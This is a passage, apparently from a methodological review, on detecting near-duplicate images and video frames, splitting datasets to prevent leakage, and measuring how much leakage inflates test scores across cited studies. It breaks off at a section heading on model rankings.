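The correlation between two images is 1 if they differ only by a uniform change in brightness or contrast. It stays close to 1 after recompression, so Leis and Ma could use it to check whether their hash matches were the same photograph. But it depends heavily on position. For example, moving a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes its correlation with the original from 1 to −1.

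Structural similarity makes the comparison in small windows. For a window $x$ in one image and the window $y$ at the same position in the other, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by almost zero in dark or flat windows. Software averages the result over all windows, so a watermark in one corner lowers the score only a little. A moving camera shifts the texture in every window, which may be why Choi and colleagues found such modest structural similarity between many neighbouring frames from swallowed cameras.

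### Comparing embeddings

Software usually compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

If two embeddings had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be $(12+12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Depending on its training, a network may give similar embeddings to a picture and its cropped, recoloured or mirrored versions, so embeddings can find copies that the other measures miss. However, two different pheasants in front of the same hedge can also have similar embeddings.

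Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *SEALECT*, used embeddings to split photographs of ships from seven collections that had no consistent sequence labels. Their system chooses pictures of ships to paste into other sea scenes. They cut out 75,878 vessels, grouped cut-outs with a similarity of at least 0.95, and kept each group on one side of the split. They then removed 630 training images whose average embedding had a similarity of at least 0.94 to a test image. This removed 3,295 vessels, about 4% of the total.

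When Mohammad and Younis tested the system, they also barred it from matching a picture with ships from the same sequence, using file names to identify sequences. File names in one collection, KOLOMVERSE, do not identify sequences, so for each of its pictures they excluded every other picture in that collection. They list relying on embeddings instead of sequence labels as one limitation of their work.

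| Measure | Changes it usually tolerates | Changes it often fails on | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference hash | Resizing, recompression, uniform brightening | Cropping, rotation, mirroring | Very dark frames, objects on a plain background |
| Pixel correlation | Recompression, uniform changes in brightness or contrast | Shifts, cropping, rotation | Smooth pictures with similar shading |
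| Structural similarity | Recompression, a small watermark | Shifts, cropping, rotation | Pictures with large flat areas of similar brightness |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Many crops and colour changes, small changes of viewpoint | Edits the network was not trained to ignore | Different objects of the same kind, different events at one place |

### Choosing a threshold

A looser threshold finds more of the real near-duplicates but also more false ones. In the best case for hashes, the 64 bits of every code would be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two unrelated images would then differ in 32 bits on average, and the chance that they differ in six or fewer would be about $4.5 \times 10^{-12}$. The 762,129 distinct images that Lobandi and colleagues collected form 290 billion pairs, so a limit of six bits would produce about one false match. A limit of ten would produce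 about 2,900.

Real collections produce false matches at much lower limits than independent random bits would, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. For Leis and Ma's cheese photographs, even a limit of four positions was probably too loose.

How strict the threshold should be depends on its purpose. Ramos and colleagues were publishing a count of leaked images, in which every false match is an error, so they had good reason to choose a strict threshold even though it missed most altered copies. When splitting a dataset, a missed pair can leak, but a false match only puts two unrelated images on the same side. A looser threshold is therefore better for splitting, unless false matches link so many images that no balanced split is possible.

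Similarity thresholds do not transfer between networks, since a similarity of 0.95 may be rare for one and common for another. The usual remedy is to sort pairs of frames by similarity and inspect those near the proposed threshold.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, suggest basing the threshold on how people will use the model. A developer collects a sample of the data the model will receive in use, measures how far each item is from its nearest neighbour in the training set, and chooses the threshold that gives similar distances between test and training items. This fits the definition of leakage used here, because the test keeps as much similarity to the training set as the model will encounter in practice. The method requires a realistic sample of future data, which the developers of a new dataset may not have. Lavertu and colleagues tested their software on peptides (short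 chains of amino acids), not on images.

Comparing every pair also takes time, since doubling a collection quadruples the number of pairs. Lavertu and colleagues avoid this with a search structure called HNSW, which links each item to some of its neighbours and finds similar items by following links to closer and closer matches. The search is approximate, and in their experiment a few test peptides were still more similar to a training peptide than the limit allowed.

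### From pairs to groups

The simplest grouping rule puts every linked pair in the same group. If image A matches B, and B matches C, then all three go into one group even if A and C look different. These groups are called connected components. In video, the rule can also keep a whole clip together through a chain of links between neighbouring frames.

But chains can also run through unrelated images. Lobandi and colleagues first grouped their photographs of data-centre hardware this way, and 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds ended up in one group, a tenth of the whole collection. They replaced the rule with one based on centres:

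1. The software goes through the images in a fixed order, with originals before augmented copies and larger images before smaller ones.
2. If an image has no group yet, it becomes the centre of a new one.
3. Every other ungrouped image whose 64-bit hash differs from the centre's in at most six positions joins that group.

An image $x$ joins the group with centre $c$ if $d_H(h(x), h(c)) \le 6$, where $h$ is the hash and $d_H$ is the Hamming distance. The hashes of two images that join the same group this way can therefore differ in at most twelve positions, however large the group is. An augmented copy from a public collection joins its source image's group regardless of its hash, unless this would push the group past 500 images. Under these rules, the largest group has 943 images. Lobandi and colleagues do not give the threshold they used in the first attempt, so that threshold may have contributed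 to the giant group.

The centre rule can separate near-duplicates. Suppose A and B differ in five positions and B and C differ in five others, so A and C differ in ten. If A comes first, B joins its group, but C is too different from A and starts a new one. A split can then put B in the training set and C in the test set, even though B and C are as similar as A and B. If B had come first, all three would be in the same group.

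Lobandi and colleagues define the leakage rate in terms of these groups. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the training set, $\mathcal{S}$ the test set, $g(x)$ the group of image $x$, and $G_{\mathcal{T}}$ the set of groups that occur in training. The leakage rate is the share of test images with a member of their own group in training:

$$L(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) = \frac{\left|\{x \in \mathcal{S} : g(x) \in G_{\mathcal{T}}\}\right|}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

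They report a leakage rate of 0.75 for a random split and 0 for theirs. The 0.75 cannot refer to the whole collection, because about 70% of the groups contain a single image, and these images, roughly 36% of the total, cannot leak by this definition. The figure presumably refers to the labelled photographs of hardware, where copies must then be more common.

The leakage rate is 0 because they kept groups whole when splitting the data. Any such split has a rate of 0, even if the groups are poor, so the formula cannot detect pairs like B and C. The groups also miss different photographs of one part from the same web page. To find what a grouping rule has missed, a developer needs to use a different measure or look at the closest remaining pairs.

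Lavertu and colleagues offer a compromise between the two rules. When joining all linked pairs produces a component too large to split, their software divides it into communities, which are clusters with many links inside them and few between them. It assigns whole communities to training or test, then deletes every training item still linked to a test item. In their own experiment, the three sets together hold on average about 8,870 of the original 11,059 peptides, a loss of about a fifth, although they describe the number of deleted items as small.

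### Wildlife cameras in the United Kingdom

Combining measures can prevent some of the false chains. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, did this for an archive of 48,364 British wildlife pictures from motion-triggered cameras, which usually take a burst of almost identical pictures each time an animal visits.

Fergus linked two pictures if they shared a capture identifier, meaning a sequence code, a ten-frame block from one memory card, or a ten-minute block from one camera. The original file names supplied such identifiers for only 38% of the archive. For the rest, the links had to come from the images themselves. With $e$ for an embedding and $h$ for a difference hash, the rule links pictures $i$ and $j$ if

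$$\cos(e_i,e_j) \ge 0.92 \quad\text{or}\quad \big[d_H(h_i,h_j) \le 2 \ \text{ and }\ \cos(e_i,e_j) \ge 0.80\big]$$

Two pictures are linked if their embeddings are very similar, or if their hashes match and their embeddings are at least fairly similar. Fergus added the similarity requirement for hash matches because dark and overexposed pictures would otherwise have connected unrelated images in the same group. Joining all linked pairs gave 27,357 groups, of which 24,321 were single pictures, about half the archive. The rest formed about 3,000 groups, averaging eight pictures each.

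After the split, Fergus searched for remaining near-duplicates and found no validation or test picture with a similarity of 0.92 or more to a training picture. A hash search, which required a similarity of 0.85, also found none. The grouping rule had already linked all such pairs, so this result shows that the software applied the rule correctly but provides little evidence about pairs the rule missed. However, 16–18% of the held-out pictures showed the same view as a training picture, with a different animal or at a different time. Whether that counts as leakage depends on whether the model is meant for the same cameras or for new ones.

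For its main test, the study used pictures from a separate citizen-science archive. A comparison of file contents showed that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidates (4.8%) were also in the training archive, and Fergus removed every sequence that contained one. Resized or re-saved copies could remain. Running the similarity rule between the two archives would have caught many of them.

### Recovering the videos from their frames

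If a dataset consists of loose video frames, a clustering algorithm may reconstruct which frames belong together. Glazner and colleagues compute a list of features for each frame and compress it to 256 numbers with PaCMAP. They then use HDBSCAN to find dense clusters among the compressed lists, and assign each whole cluster to one side of the split.

They tried this on two datasets whose source videos are known and measured how well the clusters matched the videos. The V-measure combines homogeneity $h$ (whether each cluster holds frames from only one video) with completeness $c$ (whether all frames of a video share a cluster):

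$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is a second measure of agreement, corrected for chance. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Features | ImageNet-VID: V-measure | AMI | UCF101: V-measure | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT, hand-designed | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| HOG, hand-designed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| CLIP, a trained network | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
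| DINOv3, a trained network | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

These scores do not show how much leakage would remain, because the same V-measure can result from errors with different consequences. A completeness of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.77 give a V-measure of 0.87, and no video can end up on both sides of the split. If the values are reversed, the V-measure is the same, but some videos are broken into several clusters that a split can separate. Completeness matters much more for preventing leakage, but Glazner and colleagues do not report it separately.

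HDBSCAN also leaves frames that fit no cluster unassigned. If a developer treats each unassigned frame as its own group, a split can separate it from the rest of its video. But some of the apparent errors on UCF101 may be harmless. Many of its clips come from the same longer video as other clips, so a cluster that combines two of them may be correct.

The experiment measured the quality of the clusters and not their effect on a trained model. Glazner and colleagues leave for future work a comparison of scores from object detectors trained with and without this kind of split. They also note that the results depend on HDBSCAN's settings. A developer who still knows which video each frame came from should use that information directly.

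### Blocks of time with a gap

Developers can group frames from one long recording more simply by using time stamps. They cut the recording into blocks, assign each block to training or test, and discard some video wherever a training block meets a test block. Without this gap, the last frame of one block and the first frame of the next would be near-duplicates on opposite sides of the split. The ten-minute blocks in the wildlife archive have no gap, so pictures taken at 10:09:59 and 10:10:01 get different identifiers, and only the similarity search can put them in the same group.

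With longer blocks, less video is lost to gaps. Suppose a developer cuts an hour of video into twelve five-minute blocks, assigns each block to the test set with a probability of 0.2, and discards 30 seconds at every border between the sets. Two neighbouring blocks fall on opposite sides with a probability of $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. On average, 3.5 of the eleven borders need a gap, which removes just under two minutes, or 3% of the recording. With 30-second blocks, about 38 of the 119 borders would need a gap, which would remove 19 minutes, or nearly a third of the recording. However, short blocks spread the test set over more of the recording.

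A developer can choose the gap's length by plotting the similarity of two frames against the time between them and finding where it levels off. If the camera is moving, similarity may fall to the level found between frames of different recordings. With a fixed camera the background never changes, so no gap within the recording is long enough, and only footage from another place can test whether the model relies on that background. Even a sufficient gap leaves the same people, objects and equipment on both sides of the split, much as the characters and materials persisted through the *Sintel* scenes that Woo split by time.

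### What separation costs

Removing near-duplicates after a random split can discard far more data than keeping them together from the start. In *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection*, deleting the training images that resembled a test image removed 66% of the training set. The dataset has 12,230 images from 580 videos, or about 21 per video. With 15% of the images in the test set, a video with 21 images has a 97% chance of contributing at least one test image. The random split therefore took test images from nearly every video, and each one could lead to its neighbours being deleted from the training set.

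The losses were also uneven:

| Defect | Training images before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation | 256 | 33 | 87% |
| Erosion | 52 | 11 | 79% |
| Cracks | 2,059 | 603 | 71% |
| Joint problems | 2,826 | 1,075 | 62% |
| Loose gasket | 75 | 64 | 15% |

A deformed stretch of pipe may fill many consecutive frames, while a loose gasket quickly passes out of view, which would explain part of the difference. Eleven images of erosion are very few for training a network.

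The comparison covered only the training and test sets. The validation images, which developers use to choose settings, can still have near-duplicates in both sets. Most of the remaining training images also come from the same pipes as the test images. Assigning whole videos to one side would have avoided the deletions, if there were still records of which video each frame came from.

The thesis set its hash limit at seven and describes the distance as the number of characters that differ between two codes. This makes the limit hard to compare with those in other studies. If each character stands for four bits, as is common, seven differing characters could mean 7 to 28 differing bits.

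Splitting by group loses less data but makes it harder to balance the classes, because a large group can contain most of the pictures of a rare species. Fergus therefore placed the rarest species first. For each species, small groups went into the validation set and then the test set until each held about 10% of that species' pictures, while the largest groups stayed in training. This kept the overall proportions close to 80/10/10. It also made long bursts of one animal less common in the test set than in the archive, so brief visits count for more in the score.

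Developers don't have to discard near-duplicates that are all on the training side. Lobandi and colleagues kept them because resold copies of a photograph have different watermarks and framing. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points when they trained on only one image per group, but this is barely above the difference of about one point that they consider too small to rank two single training runs. However, they withheld 10,955 near-duplicates of test images from training, about 3% of what the training set would otherwise have contained.

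### Signs visible without the data

Readers of a paper usually can't search its images for near-duplicates, but the published results may show signs of leakage. None of the common signs is conclusive.

| Sign | How leakage can cause it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy is above training accuracy | Test items resemble training items so closely that the usual gap disappears | The software averages training accuracy over a whole pass, augmentation makes the training images harder, or the test set is easy |
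| Training and test curves almost coincide | The model improves on both sets by learning the same recordings | The task is easy and there is plenty of data |
| The model almost never confuses similar classes | Ambiguous frames have labelled neighbours in training | The classes are easy to tell apart |
| The paper gives only the percentages of the split | The developers may have split single frames at random | The authors left out a detail |

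The description of the split is the most useful place to start. If a paper reports how many people or videos are in each set, a reader can judge whether the split supports the claim. If it reports only percentages, the reader can at least check whether the test set is large enough to hold all the data from one person, as with the drone gesture dataset, which has six people.

That gesture study also shows that comparing training and test accuracy can be a weak test for leakage. Its final accuracy was 99.47% on the training data and 99.09% on the test data, so if the test score was ever higher, it was earlier in training. The small gap may come from leakage, but one would also expect a small gap if the gestures were easy to recognise.

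Language models may help reviewers notice such problems. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* gave the gesture paper to six models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. Each received the same PDF and prompt, which included no earlier criticism of the paper. All six concluded that the training and test sets were not independent. They pointed to the random 90/10 split of data from six people, the nearly identical learning curves and the almost perfect confusion matrix.

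The study calls this a blind setting, but the prompt asked whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and told the models to examine the split, the confusion matrix and the learning curves. The study therefore shows that the models could explain a flaw once they had been told what to look for and where. It tested only one paper, chosen because its evaluation was already in doubt, so it can't show how often the models would report leakage where there was none, and a model that reported leakage in every paper would have done equally well.

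The models' descriptions of the evidence also need checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a published curve as showing accuracy of about 97% in the first pass through the data, while Gemini 3.0 described the same curve as rising from roughly 50% to over 90% within the first five passes. A better test would include both sound and flawed papers, use a prompt that does not mention leakage, and use the papers' code or data to establish which ones have leakage.

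## How much do near-duplicates raise a test score?

A search for near-duplicates shows how many test items have a copy in the training set, but not how many points those copies add to the score. Published differences range from less than half a point, on the cleaned versions of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, to 41 points, on the handshape images. Both the datasets and the experiments differ, and some experiments measure much more than the effect of near-duplicates.

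Inflation is the part of a test score that exists only because of leakage. Measuring it directly means training the same kind of model twice, with and without the near-duplicates, and scoring both versions on the same test items. Suppose a share $L$ of the test items have near-duplicates available for training. The model gets a share $a_1$ of those items right if it trains on the near-duplicates and $a_0$ if it doesn't. As long as the near-duplicates don't affect the other test items, the inflation is

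$$I = L\,(a_1 - a_0) \;\le\; L\,(1 - a_0)$$

If $L$ is 0.3 and the model would get 98% of those items right anyway, the inflation can't exceed 0.6 percentage points. If it would get only 60% right, the limit is 12 points. One training run measures only one of $a_1$ and $a_0$, so every experiment needs a proxy for the other.

### Comparing a random split with a grouped split

Researchers most often split the data twice, at random and by group, then train and test a model on each split and subtract one score from the other. The comparisons by patient, person and video all use this method. But the two splits have different test items, and those in the grouped split may be harder. The grouped split also has fewer sources in its training set, because it reserves whole sources for the test, while a random split puts items from nearly every source into training. The difference in scores therefore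 includes the effects of less varied training data and any difference in test difficulty, as well as the inflation from near-duplicates.

*When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) compares random splits with splits that keep related cells together, using images of cervical smears. Each microscope photograph, or field, shows several cells, which the datasets store as separate images. In SIPaKMeD, which has 4,049 cells from 966 fields, 93% of test cells in a random split share a field with a training cell. Twelve networks averaged 97.1% accuracy on random splits and 96.2% when all cells from a field were kept on the same side of the split. In CRIC, which has 11,534 cells from 400 slides, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.4% when all cells from a slide were kept together. Random splits also gave the networks 18% more fields to learn from in SIPaKMeD and 25% more slides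 in CRIC, so the drops in accuracy alone don't show how much is due to leakage.

A stricter split can also change what the score measures. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of a program will soon be removed. Their score is the probability of putting two lines in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.83 when the split kept each file together, about 0.75 when it kept together all lines that programmers had added in one batch, and 0.72 when the models had to predict forward in time. Splitting by project gave the lowest scores, but it tests whether a model transfers to projects it has no data on. For a model meant for familiar projects, treating those scores as the true ones would overstate how much leakage inflates the score.

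A separate test set helps to show which split gives the better estimate. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* reports this check for GWHD, a collection of wheat-field images, using a small object detector:

| How the developers split off the validation set | Mean average precision on validation images | On the separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Keeping related images together | 70.0 | 62.5 |

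The validation score was 18.5 points too high with the random split and 7.5 points too high with the grouped split. Something other than near-duplicates, such as test fields that look different from the training fields, must explain at least part of the remaining 7.5 points. The two detectors did about equally well on the test set, so the random split mainly inflated the validation score and hardly affected the detector.

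Larson and Leach retrained networks on seven sets of malware images after removing near-duplicates and splitting by group. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the sets, and the drop on the other two could have been chance. They controlled for training-set size, so the smaller size of the cleaned sets does not explain the drops.

### Comparing seen and unseen test items

Researchers can also measure the effect without retraining a model. They sort the test items into those with a copy in the training set (seen) and those without one (unseen), then compare a finished model's scores on the two groups.

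*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* compared perceptual hashes of the tiles in the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a dataset of satellite images on which a model has to outline buildings. Of the 60,317 validation tiles, 56,368 (93.5%) were also in the training set, as were 56,608 of the 60,697 test tiles (93.3%). The training set has 280,741 tiles, but only 29,338 are distinct if rotated and mirrored copies count as duplicates. Nearly half of those distinct tiles were also in the validation set.

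According to the supplement to the same audit, HiSup, a published network, reached an average precision of 79.7 out of 100 on seen test tiles and 65.4 on unseen ones. Its overall score was 79.4, but the test set had so few unseen tiles that this score is very weak evidence of how well HiSup would map a new place.

The 14-point gap measures inflation only if HiSup would have scored equally well on the seen and unseen tiles without training on copies of the seen ones. The audit didn't test this. The evidence that HiSup memorised at least some tiles is stronger. On validation tiles with wrong or incomplete annotations, HiSup and another network, PolyWorld, reproduced the same mistakes. Easy pictures can't explain this, because a network working from the picture alone should have outlined the buildings that the annotators missed. But these examples don't show how many of the 14 points came from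 memorisation.

Seen and unseen test items often differ in type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a benchmark of scanned documents and found that 35% of test items have a duplicate or near-duplicate in training. The share is 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, but only 4% for handwritten pages and 2% for file folders. Comparing scores on seen and unseen items would therefore partly mean comparing invoices with handwritten pages.

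Lobandi and colleagues kept near-duplicates of their test photographs out of training, but they knew which test photographs had them. Their network got 67.3% of the photographs with near-duplicates right and 62.6% of the others, a gap of 4.7 points without any such leakage. Photographs that many shops reuse may be clearer. After they added the near-duplicates to the training set, the gap was 5.2 points, and someone who had only the second network would probably have attributed all of it to leakage.

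The image-harmonisation benchmark iHarmony4 has the same problem. Its makers took real photographs and changed the colours of one object in each, and a model has to restore the original colours. One photograph can yield several such pictures, and Buljić and Muminović found 1,399 photographs with versions in both the training and the test set. They account for 1,822 of the 7,404 test pictures, or 24.6%. Buljić and Muminović scored two published models and one of their own by mean squared error, for which lower is better. The last column gives the error on shared pictures minus the error on the others, inside one source collection and at similar object sizes:

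| Model | Error on shared pictures | Error on the others | Ratio | Ratio inside HCOCO | Difference inside HCOCO with object size matched (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoveNet | 69.4 | 140.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +2.1 (−8.5 to +13.4) |
| Harmonizer | 26.4 | 133.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | −2.9 (−7.0 to +1.3) |
| Their own model | 48.8 | 149.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | −2.3 (−10.0 to +5.8) |

Errors are two to five times lower on the shared pictures, but this may not be due to memorisation, because the shared pictures also differ from the others in source and object size. 99% of them come from HCOCO, the largest of the benchmark's four source collections, compared with 44% of the others. Within HCOCO, errors on shared pictures are only about 1.5 times lower. The shared pictures also tend to have smaller recoloured objects. Since the error is averaged over the whole picture, a small object leaves most pixels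 correct whatever the model does. When Buljić and Muminović compared HCOCO pictures with objects of similar size, they detected no effect for any of the three models.

There could still be an effect, because Harmonizer's interval includes an advantage of up to 7 units, which would be substantial next to its average error of 26 on shared pictures. But two other results suggest the shared pictures differ in ways unrelated to leakage. The shared pictures were easier by the same measures before any model had processed them. DiffHarmony, another published model, also did worse on the shared pictures even inside HCOCO with object size matched, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

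### Putting the near-duplicates back

A cleaner experiment keeps the test set fixed and adds its near-duplicates to the training set. Babu and colleagues' driving experiment was similar, but it used exact copies and substituted them for other training images.

In such an experiment, Lobandi and colleagues restored the withheld near-duplicates to a training set of about 300,000 photographs of hardware. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points against model-made test labels, but by less than 0.1 against human ones. Even on the test photographs with near-duplicates in training, accuracy against the human labels rose only from 67.3% to 67.6%. Against the model-made labels, the 3.0-point rise corresponds to about 8 points on those photographs if accuracy on the others didn't change.

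A network that memorises a near-duplicate also memorises any mistake the labelling model made on it. Suppose the labelling model mistakes a SATA drive for an NVMe drive, since the two can look almost the same, and makes this mistake on both a test photograph and a resized copy in the training set. The network's memorised answer, "NVMe", then matches the model-made test label but not the human one.

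The network also memorises correct labels, but if the labelling model does about as well on the affected photographs as on the rest, copying its answers can't raise the network's score against the human labels much. The labelling model agrees with the annotators on only 66% of the test photographs, and the network already scored 64.3% without near-duplicates. Lobandi and colleagues conclude that group splits matter most where a model made the test labels, but their result doesn't show that human test labels protect a benchmark. Had the training labels been correct, the memorised answers would have been correct too, and accuracy against human labels could have risen considerably. The researchers also trained only one network with the near-duplicates included. Scores varied by up to 0.4 points between otherwise identical runs, so a rise of 3.0 points is well outside that variation, but a rise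 of 0.1 can't be distinguished from zero.

Ghosh and colleagues used a similar experiment to separate the effect of leakage from that of training-data variety. They fixed a test set of about 527 SIPaKMeD cells for each repetition and always trained on 1,100 cells. Some training sets included other cells from the same fields as the test cells, and some didn't. Independently, they drew the training cells from either 504 or 720 fields. Across 160 trained networks, including cells from the test fields raised accuracy by 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.51). Using 720 fields instead of 504 changed accuracy by 0.00 points (−0.65 to 0.64). This is good evidence that leakage, rather than a loss of variety, caused the drop on SIPaKMeD's grouped split. Ghosh and colleagues didn't run this experiment on CRIC, where the drop was much larger.

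The advantage did not depend on shared pixels, since it was 1.68 points for test cells whose pictures overlapped with no training picture and 1.78 for the rest. It also persisted when Ghosh and colleagues masked the background in both training and testing. Adjusting each test cell's colours to match an unrelated field of the same class reduced it from 1.72 to 0.46 points, so the networks probably relied on the look of a particular field, such as its staining. Removing only near-identical pictures would therefore have left most of the inflation in place. The same could happen with video if someone removes the closest frames but leaves other frames from the same recording in both the training and test sets.

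Inspecting the trained networks didn't reveal the leak either. In maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, 21.8% of the influence fell outside the cell, whether or not the training set included cells from the test fields. Ghosh and colleagues also removed most of the information about field identity that a linear classifier could extract from the networks' features, but the gap between random and grouped splits stayed the same.

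For iHarmony4, Buljić and Muminović also retrained two models, DoveNet and Harmonizer, on two versions of the training set. One version had 1,962 pictures made from photographs that also occur in the test set, and the other had the same number of unrelated pictures. The first version gave no detectable advantage on test pictures made from those photographs. The experiment is inconclusive because it had only three pairs of runs per model, and several runs stopped partway and had to be resumed. Both models did much better on the 1,962 pictures when trained on them, so they had learned something specific to those pictures, but it may not carry over to another recolouring of the same photograph.

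### Removing a whole source

Adding or removing a few thousand near-duplicates leaves the rest of the training set alone. Choi and colleagues made a much larger change to Capsule Vision 2024 by removing all training images from Kvasir-Capsule, whose 41 videos have frames in both the training and the validation set. These images are 72% of both sets. The scores below are averages over ten runs of balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the shares that a model gets right in each of the ten classes:

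| Training set | Training images | All validation images | Validation images from the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37,607 | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| A random sample | 10,596 | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| Without Kvasir-Capsule | 10,591 | 61.2% | 75.9% |
| Same class counts as the row above, but 63% from Kvasir-Capsule | 10,591 | 73.8% | 39.1% |

Removing the shared videos from training lowered the score on the full validation set from 82.5% to 61.2%, but the shared videos may not have inflated the original score by that much. Judging by the random sample, the smaller training set accounts for perhaps 5 of the 21 points lost. The apparent effect of the removal also depends on where the validation images come from, since the same models improved by 1.4 points on images from the other sources. It depends on the measure too, because plain accuracy on those sources fell by 1.4 points.

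Removing the source also removed nearly all examples of some findings. Only 66 ulcer images remained in training, all from one hospital, and the share of ulcers the model recognised fell from 97.6% to 9.6%. Because balanced accuracy averages over ten classes, ulcers alone account for 8.8 points of the 21.3-point drop.

In a further test, adding 284 Kvasir-Capsule frames to a training set that had none raised balanced accuracy from 61.0% to 70.5%. Those 284 frames can be close neighbours of only a small part of the 11,581 Kvasir-Capsule validation frames, so much of the original drop probably came from an unfamiliar camera and kinds of findings missing from the training set. However, this test also had leakage, because 84 of the added frames were validation images.

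In a more targeted removal, Choi and colleagues also deleted 1,100 training frames that closely matched a validation frame, then either 876 neighbours of those frames or 876 distant frames from the same videos and classes. Compared with deleting distant frames, deleting neighbours lowered the network's probability for the correct class by 0.32 percentage points on the matched validation frames. On comparable frames without a match, that probability rose by 0.03 points, which could be chance. Accuracy did not detectably change.

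That effect is very small, but the experiment can't measure how much the close matches themselves contribute, because every version of the training set lacked them. Accuracy on these validation frames was also above 99.5% throughout, and 93% of the frames showed normal tissue, so the neighbours could raise accuracy very little. A fairer test would use frames that are hard for the network to classify and would include a version with all the matches in the training set.

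### What may determine the size of the inflation

No experiment described here varies all the likely influences one at a time, so most explanations for why near-duplicates raise scores more on some datasets than others are still conjecture.

How much near-duplicates can raise a score depends partly on how much room it has to improve. Using the grouped score for $a_0$, the limit $L(1-a_0)$ is about 3.5 points on SIPaKMeD and 22 on CRIC. The observed differences were 1.0 and 12.1, so the difference on CRIC was also a larger share of its limit. The leakage rate alone is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Larson and Leach found similar rates in Malimg and MalNet-Tiny, but removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy much more on MalNet-Tiny than on Malimg, where the task is easy.

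A strong correlation between label and source should inflate the test score more, because a model that recognises the source can then predict the label. The video clips labelled by coin toss are the extreme case, since the source is the only thing a model can learn. Choi and colleagues tested a related effect. In the last row of their table, different classes came mainly from different sources, and balanced accuracy on the other sources fell to 39.1%, although the class counts were the same as in the row above. The model had probably learned to infer the class from the look of the source.

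The results on cervical smears show that this correlation can't be the whole explanation. Every SIPaKMeD field contains only one class, so recognising the field is enough to determine the label. CRIC slides contain a mix of classes, yet the difference between the splits was twelve times larger on CRIC. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether networks were guessing the most common class of a familiar CRIC slide, but having the slide in training moved predictions for its rarer cells away from that class. CRIC has about 29 cells per slide and SIPaKMeD about four per field, so the number of related training items may matter, but nobody has varied that number while holding everything else fixed.

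Other studies also provide little evidence on the effect of the number of copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives examples from a language model trained on questions and answers, scoring how closely the model's answer matches the wording of the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.499 for a record with near-duplicates in training, 0.086 for one that occurred once and 0.062 for one that was not in training. These examples concern training records and don't measure how much near-duplicates raise a test score. Buljić and Muminović found no consistent trend on iHarmony4 with the number of training pictures made from the same photograph.

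*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) tested how the overlap between near-duplicates affects the score. It cut sensor recordings into windows of 700 measurements and split them at random. Starting a new window every 20 measurements instead of every 2 lowered average precision across classes by a median of 0.042, and starting one every 100 lowered it by 0.256. Neighbouring windows share 99.7% of their measurements at a step of 2 and 86% at a step of 100. But a larger step also produces far fewer training windows, which could lower the score by itself. The matching test for splits by device or person compared only steps of 1 and 2, which have nearly the same overlap.

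Lobandi and colleagues tested the effect of label noise directly, though on only one dataset. Label noise raises the score when copies share the same error, as in the example of the drives, but can lower it when two copies have conflicting labels, as some identical pictures in ImageNet do. A network can also learn a labelling model's errors without near-duplicates. In Lobandi and colleagues' grouped split, the score against model-made labels was about equal to the score against human labels after training on 5% of the data, and 7 points higher after training on all of it.

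Models with more capacity to memorise may gain more from leakage. Lavertu and colleagues compared a linear model with a small neural network at predicting how well peptides kill microbes. The network's lead in correlation with the true values shrank from 0.065 on a random split to 0.022 on a stricter one. This fits the idea, but the stricter split also made the task harder. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) found that a random split raised the AUC for leukaemia detection by 0.039 for two simple classifiers working on fixed image features. The paper suggests that networks trained on the images themselves would gain more, but does not test this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a range of networks on images and found that the inflation varied little between them, from 0.7 to 1.4 points on SIPaKMeD and from 11.6 to 12.8 on CRIC.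 All of those networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet or similar collections and could probably memorise a few thousand cells, so the comparison is weak evidence about much smaller models.

The effect of dataset size on this inflation is mostly conjecture. With a larger training set, a model may already learn from other examples what it would learn from a near-duplicate, so the near-duplicate would raise the score less. On SIPaKMeD, the inflation was 1.7 points with 1,100 training cells and 1.0 with about 3,200, which fits this explanation, but the test cells were also chosen differently in the two experiments. When video frames are split at random, a larger dataset can reduce the inflation only by supplying such examples, because adding video doesn't make a test frame's neighbours any less likely to be in the training set.

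### Whether model rankings change

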